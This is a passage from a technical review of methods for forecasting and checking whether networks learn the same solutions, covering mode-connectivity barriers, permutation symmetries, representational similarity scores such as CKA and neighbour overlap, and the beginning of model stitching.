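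This is a forecast from the data encoding and the architecture, with no pilot run. It gives no order for the encoding that researchers use most, one-hot encoding, because all the frequencies in that encoding are equally strong. A one-hot encoding represents a number as a list with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, extend the theory to other kinds of operation, such as combining rotations and reflections, but they also have to assume that the quantities they rank are distinct.

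With one-hot inputs, the initial weights determine which frequency each neuron learns. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) study a two-layer network that adds its inputs. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of all the frequencies, and each frequency grows at a rate proportional to cos D, where D is the misalignment between its phases in the two layers. A frequency with D = 10 degrees initially grows about twice as fast as an equally strong one with D = 60 degrees. Growth also speeds up as a frequency gets stronger, so one frequency soon dominates the neuron. A forecaster who knows the initial weights can therefore work out before training which frequency will probably dominate.

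Width determines how much this matters for the whole network. With n = 23 there are 11 possible frequencies, and He and colleagues' 512-neuron networks learned all of them. If each neuron's winning frequency were equally likely to be any of the 11, a 20-neuron network would miss between one and two frequencies on average, and which ones it missed would vary with the seed.

Learned embeddings make the set of frequencies much less predictable. One-layer perceptrons with one-hot inputs learn about n/2 frequencies, but McCracken and colleagues found that adding a learned embedding or a second hidden layer reduces this to a few. They don't know why. For n = 59, there are 118,755 ways to choose five frequencies out of 29. If training produced one of these sets at random, two seeds of the same architecture would almost never learn the same set, so the seed baseline for exact frequencies would be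 very large.

### What was predictable before training

The difference between adding and concatenating the inputs does follow from the architecture. If a network adds the embeddings first, every first-layer neuron applies the same weights to both, so its activity before the ReLU has the form g(a) + g(b). The two phases must therefore be equal whatever the network learns, and if g is a wave of one frequency, the result is a disc. A network that concatenates its inputs has separate weights for a and b, so the phases can differ and the result can be a torus. *On the geometry and topology of representations* uses its two perceptrons as baselines for this reason.

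The same argument also implies a ranking of the logits. He and colleagues prove that in a wide network that adds its inputs, with squared units and evenly spread phases, the wrong answers 2a and 2b each get half the logit bonus that the correct answer gets. With n = 23, a network adding 8 and 6 should therefore give 14 the highest logit, followed by 16 and 12.

Researchers learned other facts only by training networks. Concatenation allows a torus but doesn't require one, since training could have made the phases equal. Learned attention can treat its two inputs differently, so its design didn't guarantee a disc, and because it can multiply, the natural guess was the Clock. Researchers also found the attention rate at which Zhong and colleagues' metrics change by training many networks. Even the argument about equal phases depends on the network learning waves, which researchers first saw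 in trained models and only later derived for simple cases.

For longer sums, the architecture limits which methods are practical. Marchetti and colleagues give a formula for the width that a two-layer network needs to add k numbers exactly:

(k + 1) 2^(k−1) ⌊n/2⌋.

With n = 59, this is 174 neurons to add two numbers and 163,328 to add ten. A recurrent network can avoid this growth by adding one number at a time, and a deeper feedforward network can avoid it by adding pairs in parallel. Marchetti and colleagues construct weights for both methods, but this proves only that the solutions exist. They find partial signs of the first method in trained recurrent networks, so it is plausible that training will find it, but this still needs testing.

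If someone had predicted in 2023 that networks with constant attention and networks with learned attention would learn different solutions, the prediction would have been right as measured by gradient symmetricity but wrong as measured by the shape of the first layer.

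## Checking a forecast with paths through the loss landscape

After training, a forecaster can test whether two models reached the same solution by measuring the loss along a straight line between their weights. The loss should stay low if the networks lie in the same valley of the loss landscape and rise along the way if a ridge separates them. The test takes little compute, but it works directly only for networks with the same architecture.

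### Measuring a barrier

Let θ_A and θ_B be the complete lists of weights of two trained networks. For any t between 0 and 1, a mixed network has the weights (1 − t)θ_A + tθ_B. Researchers run the mixed network at about ten values of t, without training it, and record the loss L at each. The barrier is

B = max over t of [L((1 − t)θ_A + tθ_B) − (1 − t)L(θ_A) − tL(θ_B)].

If B is close to zero, the networks have linear mode connectivity, where a "mode" is a well-trained setting of the weights. B depends on the data, so the same pair of networks can have no barrier on familiar inputs but a large one on unfamiliar inputs.

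The path can also be a quadratic curve that bends towards a third set of weights, which researchers train until the loss is low along the whole curve. In *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025), Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues built low-loss paths for many newer designs, even between networks trained with different settings. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) extends the search to generative models. Low-loss curves are so common that finding one is only weak evidence that two networks work the same way.

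### Reordering the hidden units

Two networks can compute exactly the same function and still have a barrier. Take a network with two hidden units,

f(x) = relu(x) − relu(−x),

which returns x. Swapping the two units changes the order of the weights but not the function. The table follows the straight line between the two versions. The loss is the squared error when the target is x and the inputs are 1 and −1.

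| t | Input weights | Output weights | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | x | 0 |
| 0.25 | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.25x | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 | (−0.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) | 0.25x | 0.56 |
| 1 | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | x | 0 |

At the midpoint, the weights cancel and the network outputs zero for every input. If we swap the second network's units back before mixing, the two lists of weights are identical and the barrier disappears.

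Reordering the units in a layer, along with their weights, leaves the network's function unchanged, a property called permutation symmetry. A layer with 512 units has more than 10¹¹⁶⁶ possible orders, so two networks trained from different seeds that learned the same solution would almost certainly store it in different orders. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) notes that linear connectivity typically fails for the raw weights but often appears once researchers account for symmetries.

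Researchers therefore align the networks first. Weight matching pairs units that have similar incoming and outgoing weights, and needs no data. Activation matching pairs units that respond similarly to the same inputs. Learned matching adjusts the alignment by gradient descent until networks made by mixing the two sets of weights have a low loss. Finding the best alignment exactly takes too much computation in large networks, so all three methods are approximate.

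### Symmetries that reordering misses

Reordering can't remove every misleading barrier. If we multiply the input weights in the example by 100 and divide the output weights by 100, the network still computes x, but halfway to the original network the output is 25.5x and the loss is about 600. Swapping the units raises the loss to about 650. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that rescaling can make the barrier between two perfect solutions arbitrarily large. It also suggests that ordinary training reaches only a small part of the possible solutions, which may be why such extreme cases are rare in practice.

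Transformers have symmetries that matter even for ordinary training runs. Attention depends on the query and key matrices only through their product, so the exchange from the two-by-two example in the first section applies to them. Rotating the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, also leaves the function unchanged if the surrounding weights rotate with it. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) measured barriers between small transformers trained from different seeds:

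| Alignment | Images, CIFAR-10 | Images, CIFAR-100 | Text, GPT-2 design |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, reordering only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching with rotations | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Someone who had tried only reordering would have found a barrier between image models that a straight low-loss line can in fact join.

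Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, transformed both networks to align them and applied the method to public language models. The barrier fell from 3.74 to 0.18 for two versions of Pythia-6.9B, one trained on a text collection and the other on the same collection without duplicates. It fell from 8.10 to 1.53 for a pair of OLMo models with 7 billion weights, and from 7.50 to 0.55 for two models with 1.8 billion weights trained on quite different text collections.

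The barrier formula understates the rise in loss here. On WikiText, the test text, the original Pythia models have a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of about 13, and their midpoint has 15.7. Mixtures a tenth of the way from either end have lower perplexities, 9.7 and 9.8, probably because Li and Shen also trained the alignment on WikiText. The barrier is 0.48 when measured between those two mixtures, and 0.18 between the original models. The aligned mixture retained other skills less well. On a set of science questions, the original Pythia-1B scored 83.9%, the aligned mixture 64.4%, and the mixture without alignment 35.5%.

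Rotary position encodings, which many language models use to represent word order, can rule out some of these transformations. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) includes models with these encodings in its connectivity tests, up to a 12-layer Llama design.

### Networks that rely on different cues

Two image classifiers can be equally accurate even though one recognises objects by their shape and the other by their background. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) asked whether low-loss paths can join such networks. They call a network invariant to an attribute if changing that attribute at random, with everything else fixed, doesn't raise its loss. Two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same attributes. Here, a mechanism means which parts of the input affect the answer, so two networks with different circuits still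 count as similar if they ignore the same attributes. The definition therefore compares networks by their outputs on unfamiliar inputs.

In their experiments, Lubana and colleagues added an artificial cue to ordinary pictures. In CIFAR-10, the cue was a three-by-three-pixel box whose position indicated the class. In a second dataset, the box's colour and position both carried information about the class, and in a third, they paired each photograph with a picture of clothing. Networks learn such simple cues more readily than they learn to recognise the objects.

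The researchers trained two convolutional designs, VGG-13 and ResNet-18, with and without the cues. They tested the networks on pictures with the cue, without it, with a random cue, and with the correct cue on a picture from another class. Quadratic paths connected the networks that used the cue to those that didn't, but straight lines did not, even after reordering the neurons. The quadratic paths kept the loss low only on the kind of data used to find them. On altered pictures, networks at different points along the path behaved differently.

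This led to the conjecture that two networks must be mechanistically dissimilar if no straight low-loss path joins them after accounting for the architecture's symmetries.

### What fine-tuning changed

Lubana and colleagues fine-tuned networks that had learned the cue, training them for another 100 passes through pictures without it. With a small or medium learning rate, the new network stayed linearly connected to the old one and still followed the cue when it was present. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared between the two networks and the new one ignored the cue. If the cue had been perfectly predictive in the original training, even a small learning rate produced a barrier, because the original network had learned nothing about the objects that it could reuse and its mechanism had to change.

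They used this result to design connectivity-based fine-tuning. One added loss term creates a barrier between the new network and the old one, and another pulls together the average representations of pictures with and without the cue. The table shows results for ResNet-18 networks trained first on CIFAR-10 with the box in 70% of the pictures and then on 2,500 clean pictures. In the last column, the box and the picture indicate different classes, and the score is the share of answers that match the box, so chance is about 10%.

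| Method | Accuracy without box | Accuracy with random box | Answers that follow the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 75.8% | 27.7% | 78.6% |
| Retraining the last layer only | 70.9% | 29.9% | 65.8% |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 73.2% | 72.3% | 8.6% |
| The same without the barrier term | 75.9% | 72.1% | 18.6% |

Ordinary fine-tuning looks successful to a developer who tests only on clean pictures, but the network still relies on the box almost as much as before.

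The last row suggests that the barrier term contributed little on CIFAR-10. But on CIFAR-100, removing it raised the share of answers that followed the cue from 21.2% to 88.9%, about the same as ordinary fine-tuning. This is better evidence that leaving the original valley helps change the mechanism, although 21.2% is still far above chance for 100 classes.

### Language models that differ only in their seed

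The cue experiments created different mechanisms on purpose, but Juneja, Bansal and colleagues also found them in ordinary training in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022). They studied copies of BERT, a pretrained language model, that other researchers had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in data order and the initial weights of the final layer.

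Some copies relied on shared words. Given "The dog scared the cat", such a model may accept "The dog was scared by the cat" because the important words are the same. Straight lines between the five models that resisted this shortcut best had low loss on familiar data, as did lines between the five that resisted it worst. Lines from one group to the other crossed a barrier. Attempts to reorder the units made no difference, because the best alignment found was the original order.

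The researchers then grouped the models by the largest barrier on any part of the line between each pair. These clusters were a much better predictor of how a model would handle the misleading sentences than the sharpness of its minimum. Models trained to recognise paraphrases also formed clusters.

This is probably the most useful result for checking a forecast. The barriers were measured on familiar data, so a forecaster doesn't have to know in advance which rules the models might have learned. However, the clusters also differed in accuracy on that data, so the barriers may partly reflect ordinary differences in quality.

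### Whether a barrier proves a difference

Lubana and colleagues' conjecture is hard to apply because a failed search for an alignment doesn't prove that none exists. They searched with activation matching, which removed only a quarter of the barrier between Theus and colleagues' image transformers on CIFAR-10. They argue that symmetries other than reordering are unlikely to matter for networks that ordinary training finds. This may be true of convolutional networks, but the transformer results contradict it as a general rule.

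*Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work reporting that a ResNet-20 had to be 32 times wider than usual before reordering gave linear connectivity. A barrier could therefore appear between two networks of normal width even if both ignore the cue. The natural baseline is the barrier between two networks trained on the same data with different seeds and aligned in the same way.

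The theorem in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* concerns the converse, for a simplified network with one hidden layer. Two such networks can't be linearly connected if they rely on attributes of different complexity, measured by the number of straight pieces needed to separate the classes. The theorem doesn't show that networks relying on the same attributes must be connected, which the conjecture requires.

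A zero barrier doesn't always mean that two networks learned the same solution, either. The two matrices from the first section fit the same training data but give different outputs for the input (0, 1). If each is the only weight matrix of a linear network, every weighted average of them also fits the training data, so the barrier is zero. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge this exception and expect it to be rare in practice. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) points out that networks along curved paths make different predictions on test data.

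A barrier is good evidence that two networks use different mechanisms only if it remains after thorough alignment and exceeds the seed baseline. If there is no barrier, the networks probably use similar mechanisms on the kind of data used to measure it, but they may still differ on other data. Learned matching also needs a control, which would be easy to run on small models. Researchers could try to align a transformer that counts brackets with one that checks their nesting. If the barrier disappeared, learned matching would be too flexible to tell different mechanisms apart.

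### Why barriers arise

In *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity*, Singh, Adilova and colleagues (2024) compare training to two people walking down a mountain in fog. A high ridge may come between them if they separate near the top, but probably only a small one if they separate lower down.

They also estimate the height of the barrier from the two end points. Let Δ be the difference between the networks' weights, and H_A and H_B the matrices of second derivatives that describe how the loss curves around each network. The barrier at t is approximately

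½ t(1 − t) Δᵀ(tH_A + (1 − t)H_B)Δ.

If the loss has the same curvature at both solutions, the barrier at the midpoint is one eighth of the curvature times the squared distance between them, so doubling the distance makes the barrier four times as high. The local learning coefficient can't replace this estimate because it describes the low-loss region around one solution and doesn't measure the distance to another.

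The formula assumes that the loss keeps curving upwards as it does near each end of the path. For the two ReLU networks in the example, it predicts a barrier of 4, but the true barrier is 1. For ResNet-20 networks trained on CIFAR-10, Singh and colleagues found the predictions roughly right, even though the networks were far apart.

The architecture can change which solutions are connected. In their work on symmetry, Zhao and colleagues find that the perfect solutions of a linear network with three layers of one weight each form four separate pieces, and that adding a skip connection joins two of them.

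### Comparing different architectures

A straight line needs a common weight space. Each weight in one network must have a counterpart in the other, and a convolutional network and a transformer have no such correspondence, so there is no midpoint to test. Li and Shen name the need for compatible architectures as a limitation of their own method. (Stitching, which joins parts of two models through a small trained map, avoids this problem.)

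A forecaster can still use barriers within each architecture. Suppose the runs of architecture A form two clusters, as do those of architecture B. Testing a few models from each cluster on unfamiliar inputs could show which clusters follow the same rule. The forecaster can then use the cluster sizes to estimate the shares a and b in the formula (a − b)² for the excess disagreement. Only the tests on unfamiliar inputs compare the two architectures, but the clusters show where to look for differences.

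Barrier heights aren't directly comparable between architectures. Ito and colleagues found that widening a network makes linear connectivity much more likely, even without reordering. Their explanation is that each layer of the mixed network outputs a weighted sum of the two original layers' outputs. A very wide mixed network might therefore work by combining two different solutions, in which case a low barrier would be weaker evidence that the original networks share a mechanism.

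If the architectures differ only in width, the narrow network can be embedded in the wider one. In the ReLU example, adding a third hidden unit with zero weights leaves the function unchanged and gives the network as many weights as a three-unit network. Theus and colleagues used a similar idea to align image transformers with embeddings of 256 and 512 numbers. The loss rose notably near the smaller network, and they found zero-loss mixtures only by moving towards the larger one. This result is much weaker than finding low loss along the whole line between the two networks.

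A shallower network with skip connections could similarly be embedded in a deeper one, since an extra block whose output weights are zero leaves the network's output unchanged. A convolution is also a fully connected layer in which many weights are zero and others are equal, so a convolutional network fits inside a much larger fully connected one. But training the larger architecture might never lead to the embedded solution, and a barrier could reflect the embedded network's unusual position.

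### Forecasting connectivity from early training

Two runs that share the start of their training often end up linearly connected. According to Singh and colleagues, the shared part usually needs to be around 10% of the whole run. In their own experiment, they trained a ResNet-20, made two copies at a chosen point and continued training the copies on differently ordered data. Copies made before training had a wide ridge between them throughout. Copies made after one or two passes through the data descended together at first, but a lower ridge appeared between them within another 10 to 20 passes and lasted until the end. Copies made after 15 passes had only a small bump between them.

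A barrier can therefore be visible long before training ends. Singh and colleagues say it is still an open question whether an early measurement can predict the barrier's final height. Juneja and colleagues give some reason for optimism about predicting which rule a model will follow. In their paraphrase task, models near the edge of a cluster sometimes moved to the other cluster, but those near the centre became more firmly settled as training continued.

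Both results concern runs of one architecture, and Juneja and colleagues' models also shared their pretrained weights. Two different architectures can't share starting weights. A forecaster could instead make copies at several stages of a pilot run in each architecture and find the stage after which the copies nearly always follow the same rule. If that stage comes early, short pilot runs may be enough to estimate how often each architecture learns each rule. There is reason for caution, though, because Fehlauer and colleagues' larger language models first diverged between seeds and later became more similar.

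## Checking a forecast with representational similarity

Comparing hidden layers works for networks with different architectures, unlike the barrier test. Researchers give both networks the same inputs and check whether inputs that are close together in one network's hidden layer are also close together in the other's. The layers can have different widths, and researchers don't have to match individual units.

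### Two scores and an example

Suppose n inputs produce a table of hidden activity X in one network and Y in the other, with one row per input and one column per hidden unit. Subtract each column's average from it. Linear CKA, which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced for comparing networks, is then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two layers differ only by a rotation and an overall change of scale. It falls if one layer stretches some directions more than others.

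Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap uses less information. For each input i, let N_A(i) and N_B(i) be the k inputs closest to it in each network. The score is the average over all inputs of

|N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

This score is also unaffected by rotation, overall scale, or any distortion that leaves every input with the same neighbours. Most of the studies below use k = 10 and first scale each row to the same length, so that closeness depends on the angle between two patterns.

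The two-by-two networks from the first section, which compute the same function, show how the scores behave.

| Input | Original hidden pair | Altered hidden pair | Nearest neighbour, original | Nearest neighbour, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P = (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Q | R |
| Q = (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (3, 1) | P | R |
| R = (−2, 3) | (−2, 3) | (0, 1) | P | P |

Only R keeps its nearest neighbour, so the overlap for k = 1 is 1/3. CKA is 0.41. If the second network had only rotated or doubled the hidden pairs, both scores would be 1. (With three inputs, random neighbours would match half the time, so real comparisons need many more inputs.)

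One way to check a similarity score is to test whether it can match the layers of two networks that differ only in their seed. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) reports that CKA could do this, while older scores based on canonical correlation could not.

### The claim that capable models converge

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* compared 78 image models with various architectures, training objectives and datasets. Models that did well on many visual tasks had more neighbours in common than models that did well on few. The paper also took 1,024 Wikipedia images and compared each image's neighbours in an image model with its caption's neighbours in a language model. The better the language model was at predicting text, the more the neighbours overlapped.

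The paper offers three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models can get closer to the best representation, and models' bias towards simple solutions may grow with their size. If this is right, a forecaster could predict whether two models will match from their size and breadth of training, and largely ignore their architectures.

The highest overlap between text and images in the original study was only 0.16, and the study leaves open whether this means strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement. The result also depended on the score used. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that the original study found only a very weak trend with CKA.

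The second test is also weak evidence about architecture. Its language models were transformers, and so were the 17 image models that later studies reused from it. The two groups differed most in the kind of data. In the first test, architecture varied along with the objective and the dataset, so the effect of architecture is hard to isolate.

### Correcting for width and depth

Gröger and colleagues call their revised claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They begin with two ways larger models can get higher similarity scores without being more alike.

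The first is width, which affects the CKA that two unrelated layers get by chance. If both layers contained only independent noise in d directions, their CKA over n inputs would be about d/(n + d), which is 0.80 for 4,096 directions and 1,024 inputs. Real activity is concentrated in fewer directions, so the chance score is lower, but it still tends to rise with width. In the text–image comparisons, the ratio of width to number of inputs ranged from 0.19 to 8. Neighbour overlap has a chance level of k/(n − 1) at any width, where k is the number of neighbours. This is about 0.01 for 10 neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

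Depth can also raise the similarity score. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, so two 32-layer models have 1,024 chances for a high score, while two 12-layer models have 144.

The correction has four steps:

1. Calculate the score s exactly as it will be reported, including the search for the best pair of layers.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, so that each input is paired with a random one in the other model. Use the same shuffle for every layer, repeat the whole calculation, and do this a few hundred times.
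3. Put the real score and the shuffled scores in order, and let τ be the value at the 95th percentile.
4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

For example, a raw CKA of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80 becomes 0.25. A neighbour overlap of 0.15 with a threshold of 0.02 becomes 0.13, so it hardly changes.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs, each with one language model and one image model. The table gives the correlation between each score and the language model's capability.

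| Score | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (the mismatch left after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

*RL's Razor* (2025) also defines a hybrid score, which is CKA restricted to pairs of inputs that are neighbours in both models. This score kept its trend too. The models increasingly agreed on which inputs were neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours were.

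In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues found a similar pattern in astronomy. They tested eleven families of models on galaxy images and spectra, without further training on astronomical data. Models that better predicted physical properties, such as a galaxy's mass, had representations with more similar sets of neighbours, but not more similar global geometry.

### From a thousand items to fifteen million

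Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1% of the collection. In a collection that small, a photograph of a car may have only a few other vehicles near it, so an image model and a language model can share neighbours because nothing closer is available. With millions of items, the nearest neighbour in the image model may be a car in the same pose, while the nearest in the language model may be a caption about the same make.

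*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding items to the collection. It compared the image model DINOv2 with the language model OpenLLaMA.

| Neighbours counted | 1,024 items | 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| k = 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |

The score stayed stable when k was kept at 1% of the collection, which is 150,000 neighbours in the largest one. An overlap of 0.008 is still far above chance, since random neighbours would match less than once in a million. But it's hard to call two representations the same if they disagree about more than 99% of the closest items.

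Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data scored much higher. In the larger collections, two sizes of OpenLLaMA, or two different image models, had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62, so a larger collection doesn't make every score drop sharply.

With a million items, better language models still agreed more with DINOv2 on the nearest 1% of items, but no longer on the nearest ten. Koepke and colleagues argue that the "local" agreement in the Aristotelian paper is therefore coarse, because ten neighbours among 1,024 items is also about 1%. They also tested recent language models on the original 1,024 items. When capability was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models did not follow the line fitted to the older ones, and their agreement with DINOv2 levelled off.

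The most useful numbers for a forecast about two language models come from a separate experiment on ImageNet photographs and their written descriptions. Koepke and colleagues listed the distances between all pairs of items in each model's representation and calculated the rank correlation between the lists. Six language models, some from different families, had correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 for items within a single class. Across all classes, image models from the same family reached about 0.95, while DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 reached 0.82. Language models from different families can therefore agree in considerable detail when they read the same text. These numbers don't isolate the effect of architecture, because the models may share training data and a broadly similar design.

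### Replies and remaining disagreements

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that the Aristotelian paper mixed up two distinctions. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. They added a global score that ignores distances, based on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. The share of links two models had in common generally rose with capability, even after correction. When they also required shared links to have closely matching lengths, the scores fell and the trend flattened, both locally and globally. They conclude that models converge on which items are related, but much less on the distances between them.

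The tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of those shared by image and language models. The tree score therefore mostly repeats the local result for k = 1.

They also defend global convergence against the Aristotelian correction. The pair of layers with the highest chance score tends to set the threshold τ, and it may not be the pair with the highest real score. If the chance score grows faster with model size than the real score, the correction can remove or reverse a trend. The table shows the rank correlation between a language model's size and its CKA with image models.

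| Language-model family | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

At a fixed layer, the corrected trend kept its sign in all four families. The correction also hardly changed debiased CKA, a version of CKA whose chance level is zero at any width. Shi and colleagues conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

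However, the researchers also found that a preprocessing step can reverse the trend with model size, which makes the trend poor evidence for any forecast about larger models. For the BLOOMZ models at middle depth, CKA and neighbour overlap both rose with size when the researchers first clipped extreme activity, as the original study did, but both fell with size without clipping (correlations of −1.00 and −0.92). The trends for LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA are also based on only three model sizes each.

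Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse in large collections to the change of scale, since ten neighbours cover a shorter distance in a denser collection. This explains why the score falls, but it doesn't show that the models agree on fine detail. When the collection in their own test grew from 256 to 16,384 images, overlap between image and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, while overlap between Pythia models trained from different seeds barely changed.

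In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) partly defend the original trend. They compared 21 language models, including newer ones, with DINOv3. On detailed human-written captions, the correlation between general knowledge and neighbour overlap was 0.66, and still 0.59 after they shortened the captions to a tenth of their length. On the noisy Wikipedia captions, it was 0.46. Scores on a science test also correlated with overlap, but scores on a mathematics test didn't.

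These experiments again used ten neighbours among 1,024 items, so the objection about fine detail still applies. Overlap between text and image models reached about 0.3 on the better captions, compared with about 0.5 between models trained on the same kind of data.

There is good evidence that models share coarse neighbourhoods, but the evidence that they converge on a single geometry is much weaker, and hardly any of it comes from varying the architecture while keeping the data fixed.

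### Whether similar representations mean similar computation

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 16 language models from 8 families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. The models have 1.5 to 72 billion weights. Most of the results come from the 14 smaller models, which form 91 pairs.

They divided each model's layers at the point where a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on hidden activity) could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. This suggests that the models encode a question in similar ways but process it differently later. The drop may also occur because late layers prepare predictions over each model family's own token vocabulary, which could lower CKA even if the reasoning were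 the same.

Similarity was also higher on problems that few models solved (0.897) than on problems that most solved (0.830). The pattern was reversed for mathematics problems. A forecaster therefore can't assume that models with similar representations succeed for the same reason.

Usama and Chang then tested whether the shared information affected the answers. A probe trained on one model predicted another model's correctness with 66% accuracy, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. When they removed the directions that this kind of probe relied on, only 1.5% of answers changed. On the 224 problems that at least 10 of the 14 models had solved, 5.5% changed.

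This is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. The probe's advantage was about three percentage points, and the 1.5% is based on very few problems, since all 14 models solved only five. The removed directions also carried information about whether an answer would be right, which is different from the information a model needs to produce it. The shared representations might affect the answers in other ways.

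Untrained models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, higher than the trained models' average of 0.612. A high raw score can therefore come from the inputs and the general design of transformers, even when the models have learned nothing in common.

As the two-by-two example showed, a linear network can compute one function with many different hidden representations. Braun and colleagues sort these solutions into types. The data fix all the similarities between inputs in solutions with task-specific representations, but leave them almost unconstrained in task-agnostic ones. The researchers could even choose weights that arranged the hidden patterns in the shape of an elephant without changing the network's outputs.

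Linear predictivity, a common score in neuroscience, measures how well a linear regression can predict one network's hidden activity from another's. In tests on these networks, pairs with the same function scored slightly higher on average than pairs with different functions, but whether the solutions were task-agnostic or task-specific mattered much more. Task-agnostic representations were good predictors because they kept information about the input that the task didn't need. Task-specific representations had discarded that information, so they predicted task-agnostic ones poorly. The same two networks can therefore get a high score in one direction and a low score in the other. Correlations between the networks' similarity tables were equally unreliable when a task-agnostic network was involved.

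Noise in the weights favours task-specific solutions. For networks that fit the training data equally well, and with suitably scaled noise, the expected loss rises with

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²,

where the columns of X are now the training inputs. For the two-by-two networks with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), this sum is proportional to the expected squared gradient calculated earlier, so it ranks them in the same way. Robustness to noisy inputs doesn't favour task-specific representations in this way, and neither does accuracy on new data.

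Braun and colleagues found the same freedom in a nonlinear network trained on handwritten digits. They rearranged its hidden activity into a picture of two elephants without changing its answer to any training image. They had to do this deliberately, since ordinary training from small initial weights had produced a task-specific representation. Such extreme mismatches may therefore be rare between unaltered networks.

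### A procedure for checking a forecast

Suppose a forecast holds that architectures A and B will learn matching representations. The following test would use the evidence above:

1. **Choose the inputs.** Include unfamiliar inputs if the forecast covers them, and use about 10,000 in total. Raw CKA would need far more for wide layers. With 4,096 directions of pure noise, it takes about 78,000 inputs to bring the chance score down to 0.05.
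2. **Choose the scores.** Use debiased CKA for global geometry, and neighbour overlap with k = 100 and k = 10 for the nearest 1% and 0.1%. Shi and colleagues found that scores for these two values of k were within 4% of each other when k was the same fraction of the collection, while k = 1 was less consistent.
3. **Fix the layers and the preprocessing in advance.** If the test searches for the best pair of layers, repeat the search in every shuffle. Report the scores with and without clipping.
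4. **Use two null comparisons.** Shuffled inputs give the score for unrelated representations. Untrained copies of A and B give the similarity that was there before any learning.
5. **Measure the seed baseline.** Five seeds of each architecture give ten pairs within A, ten within B and 25 mixed pairs. Many pairs share a model, so estimates of uncertainty should resample models instead of pairs.

If S is the average score for each kind of pair, the counterpart of the excess disagreement from the first section is the shortfall

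½ (S(A,A) + S(B,B)) − S(A,B).

For example, suppose the overlap for k = 100 is 0.62 within A, 0.60 within B and 0.60 between them, a shortfall of 0.01. For k = 10, suppose the values are 0.60, 0.56 and 0.50, a shortfall of 0.08. With a tolerance of 0.03, the forecast would be right about coarse neighbourhoods and wrong about fine ones.

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
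| Coarse and fine scores both match the seed baseline | The chosen layers arrange these inputs in the same way | Whether later layers use the arrangement in the same way |
| Only the coarse score matches | The models share broad categories | Whether they treat similar inputs alike |
| Both scores are below the baseline | The representations differ more than a change of seed explains | Whether the outputs or the algorithm differ |
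| The scores are no higher than for untrained models | There is no evidence of learned similarity | Whether another layer or score would show some |

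## Checking a forecast by joining parts of two models

Stitching directly tests whether a simple conversion would let a hidden layer in one network replace a hidden layer in another, which can be possible even when the two layers get a low similarity score. Researchers run the first layers of one network, convert the result with a small trained map, and pass it to the last layers of the other network. Recent experiments show that good performance by the combined network often doesn't mean the two layers hold similar information, although researchers have usually concluded that it does.

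### How stitching works

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train both networks, then freeze their weights.
2. Choose a cut point in each. The front model supplies the layers before its cut, and the end model supplies the layers after its own.
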